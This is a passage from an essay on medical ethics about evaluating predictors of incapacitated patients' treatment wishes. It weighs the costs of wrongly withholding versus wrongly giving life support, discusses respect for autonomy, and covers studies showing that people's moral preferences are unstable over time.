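Doctors face a similar choice between errors when they predict whether a patient will recover. *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Critically Ill Adults with Status Epilepticus* (Madzar, Rajajee and colleagues, 2026) covers prolonged seizures that can leave people in a coma for weeks. If a doctor wrongly predicts a poor outcome, the family may agree to withdraw life support from someone who would have recovered. The guideline panel, which included a patient representative, agreed that most patients and surrogates would find this "far more undesirable" than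 a long period of uncertainty.

The panel therefore set a high standard, and none of the clinical signs or scoring systems it examined predicted death in hospital well enough to meet that standard. Given one patient who died and one who survived, one scoring system gave the patient who died the higher score 63% to 84% of the time, depending on the study. But at one common cut-off, only 27% to 33% of the patients it marked as likely to die died. A family that gave up on treatment because of this score would usually be doing so for a patient who could have survived.

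This is good evidence that experts treat one kind of error as far worse than the other, but it concerns patients' outcomes, not their preferences. The panel was also weighing a wrongful death against a period of uncertainty, not against a long period of unwanted treatment. It recognised that many people find months or years of dependence on life support unacceptable. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which most of the seriously ill patients rated needing a breathing tube or feeding tube to live as no better than death.

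Giving unwanted treatment is at least easier to correct than withholding treatment the patient wanted. If a relative finds a letter in which the patient refuses life support, doctors can stop it, though the patient has already endured some of it. They can't act on a letter asking for life support if the patient has already died without it.

The surveys behind Shalowitz and colleagues' rule give a rough idea of how patients themselves compare the two errors. Many Americans want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of a state of health they find acceptable. Suppose someone is exactly indifferent at 1%. Let G be how much better than death an acceptable recovery is for them, and L how much worse than death it is to survive in an unacceptable state. Then

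0.01 × G = 0.99 × L,

so G is 99 times L. Denying this person a treatment with an even chance of success would cost them 49 times as much as treating them when there was no hope. The calculation takes answers about tiny probabilities at face value, which is risky, but even a much smaller ratio would favour treating when in doubt.

However, this ratio can't be right for the 20 patients who refuse. If someone turns down a treatment with an even chance of an acceptable recovery, and is weighing only these outcomes, L must be larger than G for them. Evaluators therefore need to ask people who would refuse how bad unwanted treatment is, and people who would accept how bad denial is, because those are the people each error harms. A survey average mostly reflects people who want treatment, so it may badly understate t.

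Researchers could make surrogate studies much more useful by reporting the two kinds of error separately, since they already have both answers for every pair. They could also group the scenarios by the patient's chance of recovery, which doctors can estimate without knowing what the patient wants. Anyone could then apply their own values of t and d to the results.

### Whether a wrong prediction is a wrong in itself

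Some people would reject this weighing of harms altogether. The purpose of substituted judgement is to respect the patient, and respect may not depend on consequences. Some Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions in all circumstances. If a doctor wrongly predicts that such a patient would consent and gives the transfusion, the doctor has overridden the patient's decision about their own body, even if the patient recovers completely and never finds out.

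If every wrong prediction is a failure of respect, and everyone has an equal right to decide, then only the number of errors matters, and the uniform and selective predictors are equally bad. This is a stronger argument for accuracy than the claim that an accurate model will be useful for other decisions, because it applies even if the model has only one use.

But patients care more about some errors than others. If asked, while still able to decide, which predictor doctors should use for them, someone who would much rather be kept alive by mistake than left to die by mistake would choose the uniform one. Using the selective predictor for this person because it is equally accurate would go against their wishes. Substituted judgement requires the decision the patient would have made, and this can include a decision about which mistake to risk.

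This reply is convincing when doctors know how bad a particular patient would consider each error. It is weaker when they have only average costs for a group, because the preferences of the 80 patients who want treatment then largely determine what happens to the 20 who don't. Judging predictors by accuracy doesn't protect that minority either, since the uniform predictor is right 80% of the time but wrong about every patient who would refuse.

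Funer and Hempeler raise a different objection, which applies to accuracy as well as regret. They argue that an advance directive, in which people record their treatment decisions beforehand, is a choice and not merely evidence of a preference. Even a correct prediction is not something the patient chose. They accept that predictors may help when no directive exists, but they want at least as much effort to go into helping people write one. Earp and colleagues agree that respecting autonomy involves more than satisfying preferences. If so, no score for predictions can fully measure respect for autonomy, though a correct prediction is still better than a wrong one.

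Patients may also care who makes the decision. Most want their loved ones to decide for them. Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 experienced surrogates, and 21 supported using a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate. The other five said they wouldn't use one because they decided by the patient's best interests. The interviewees commonly thought that surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made.

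Some patients might prefer a mistaken decision by their spouse to a correct one by a computer. A measure of regret based only on the treatment leaves out their preference about who decides.

### When people change their answers

Studies of kidney allocation suggest that people often lack the single settled preference that the example of the hundred patients assumes. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs recurred in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features varied.

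People departed from their usual answer about 1% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and about 10% to 18% of the time on controversial pairs. Haste is unlikely to explain this, because people took longer over their unusual answers. On one pair, these took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual answer. People changed their answers most when a Bradley–Terry model fitted to their choices gave the two patients similar scores.

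A larger study by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), *Moral Change or Noise?*, had similar results. The 404 people it analysed, who had each completed at least three sessions, changed their answers to repeated pairs about 6% to 20% of the time. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less the two models agreed. Some people seemed to consider fewer features over time, while others varied for no clear reason. Prediction errors were 5% to 16% higher for people whose answers and models were both unstable.

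Interviews suggest that some of these changes are genuine. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025), 4 of 20 people changed their opinions about kidney allocation while discussing them, and 6 expressed uncertainty about their judgements.

Participants in all these kidney studies judged how to treat strangers. People may be more certain about their own care, but they change their minds about that too. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably.

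Unstable answers limit how accurate any predictor can be. If someone gives their usual answer 86% of the time, a predictor that knows the usual answer will match only 86% of their responses. Two responses from the same person will agree only 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). A surrogate who is right 68% of the time may therefore be closer to the best possible accuracy than it seems. To find out how close, researchers would have to ask patients the same questions more than once.

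Measured regret has the same problem, because a model can appear to cause a loss when it only disagrees with an answer the person doesn't usually give. The effect is smaller if people are inconsistent mostly when little is at stake. Suppose half of all choices have a stake of 10 and people always answer them consistently, while the other half have a stake of 1 and people depart from their usual answer 14% of the time. A model that always predicts the usual answer will appear to be wrong 7% of the time, but to lose only about 1% of the total stake.

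The kidney studies can't confirm that wavering is this harmless, because a small gap in Bradley–Terry scores may reflect inconsistent choices rather than low stakes. A patient might waver about dialysis because they don't understand what it involves, and a wrong choice could then leave them much worse off.

A genuine change of mind is a different problem. Suppose a woman says in January that she would accept a breathing machine, sees a friend live on one, says in June that she would refuse it, and loses capacity in July. Substituted judgement clearly favours the June answer. But if she had said yes in the morning and no in the evening for no apparent reason, there would be no obvious "true" preference to measure regret against. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI system should follow the earlier preference, the later one, both, or neither, but their data aren't enough to answer the question.

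One option is to use the share of sessions in which a patient wants treatment as the probability that they want it. If a patient wants treatment in seven out of ten sessions, the expected regret is 0.3t for treating and 0.7d for withholding, so doctors should treat unless t is more than about 2.3 times d. This method gives a hurried answer as much weight as a considered one, which may be a mistake. But it fits a suggestion in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) that models may need to match the distribution of people's choices instead of predicting a single choice.

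An evaluator can also check whether unstable preferences would change the ranking of two predictors. Suppose some of the 20 patients whom the selective predictor wrongly leaves untreated would later refuse treatment, and nobody else changes their mind. If denying wanted treatment is ten times as bad as giving unwanted treatment, at least 17 of the 20 would have to change their minds before the selective predictor had less regret than the uniform one. If it is 1.2 times as bad, two would be enough.
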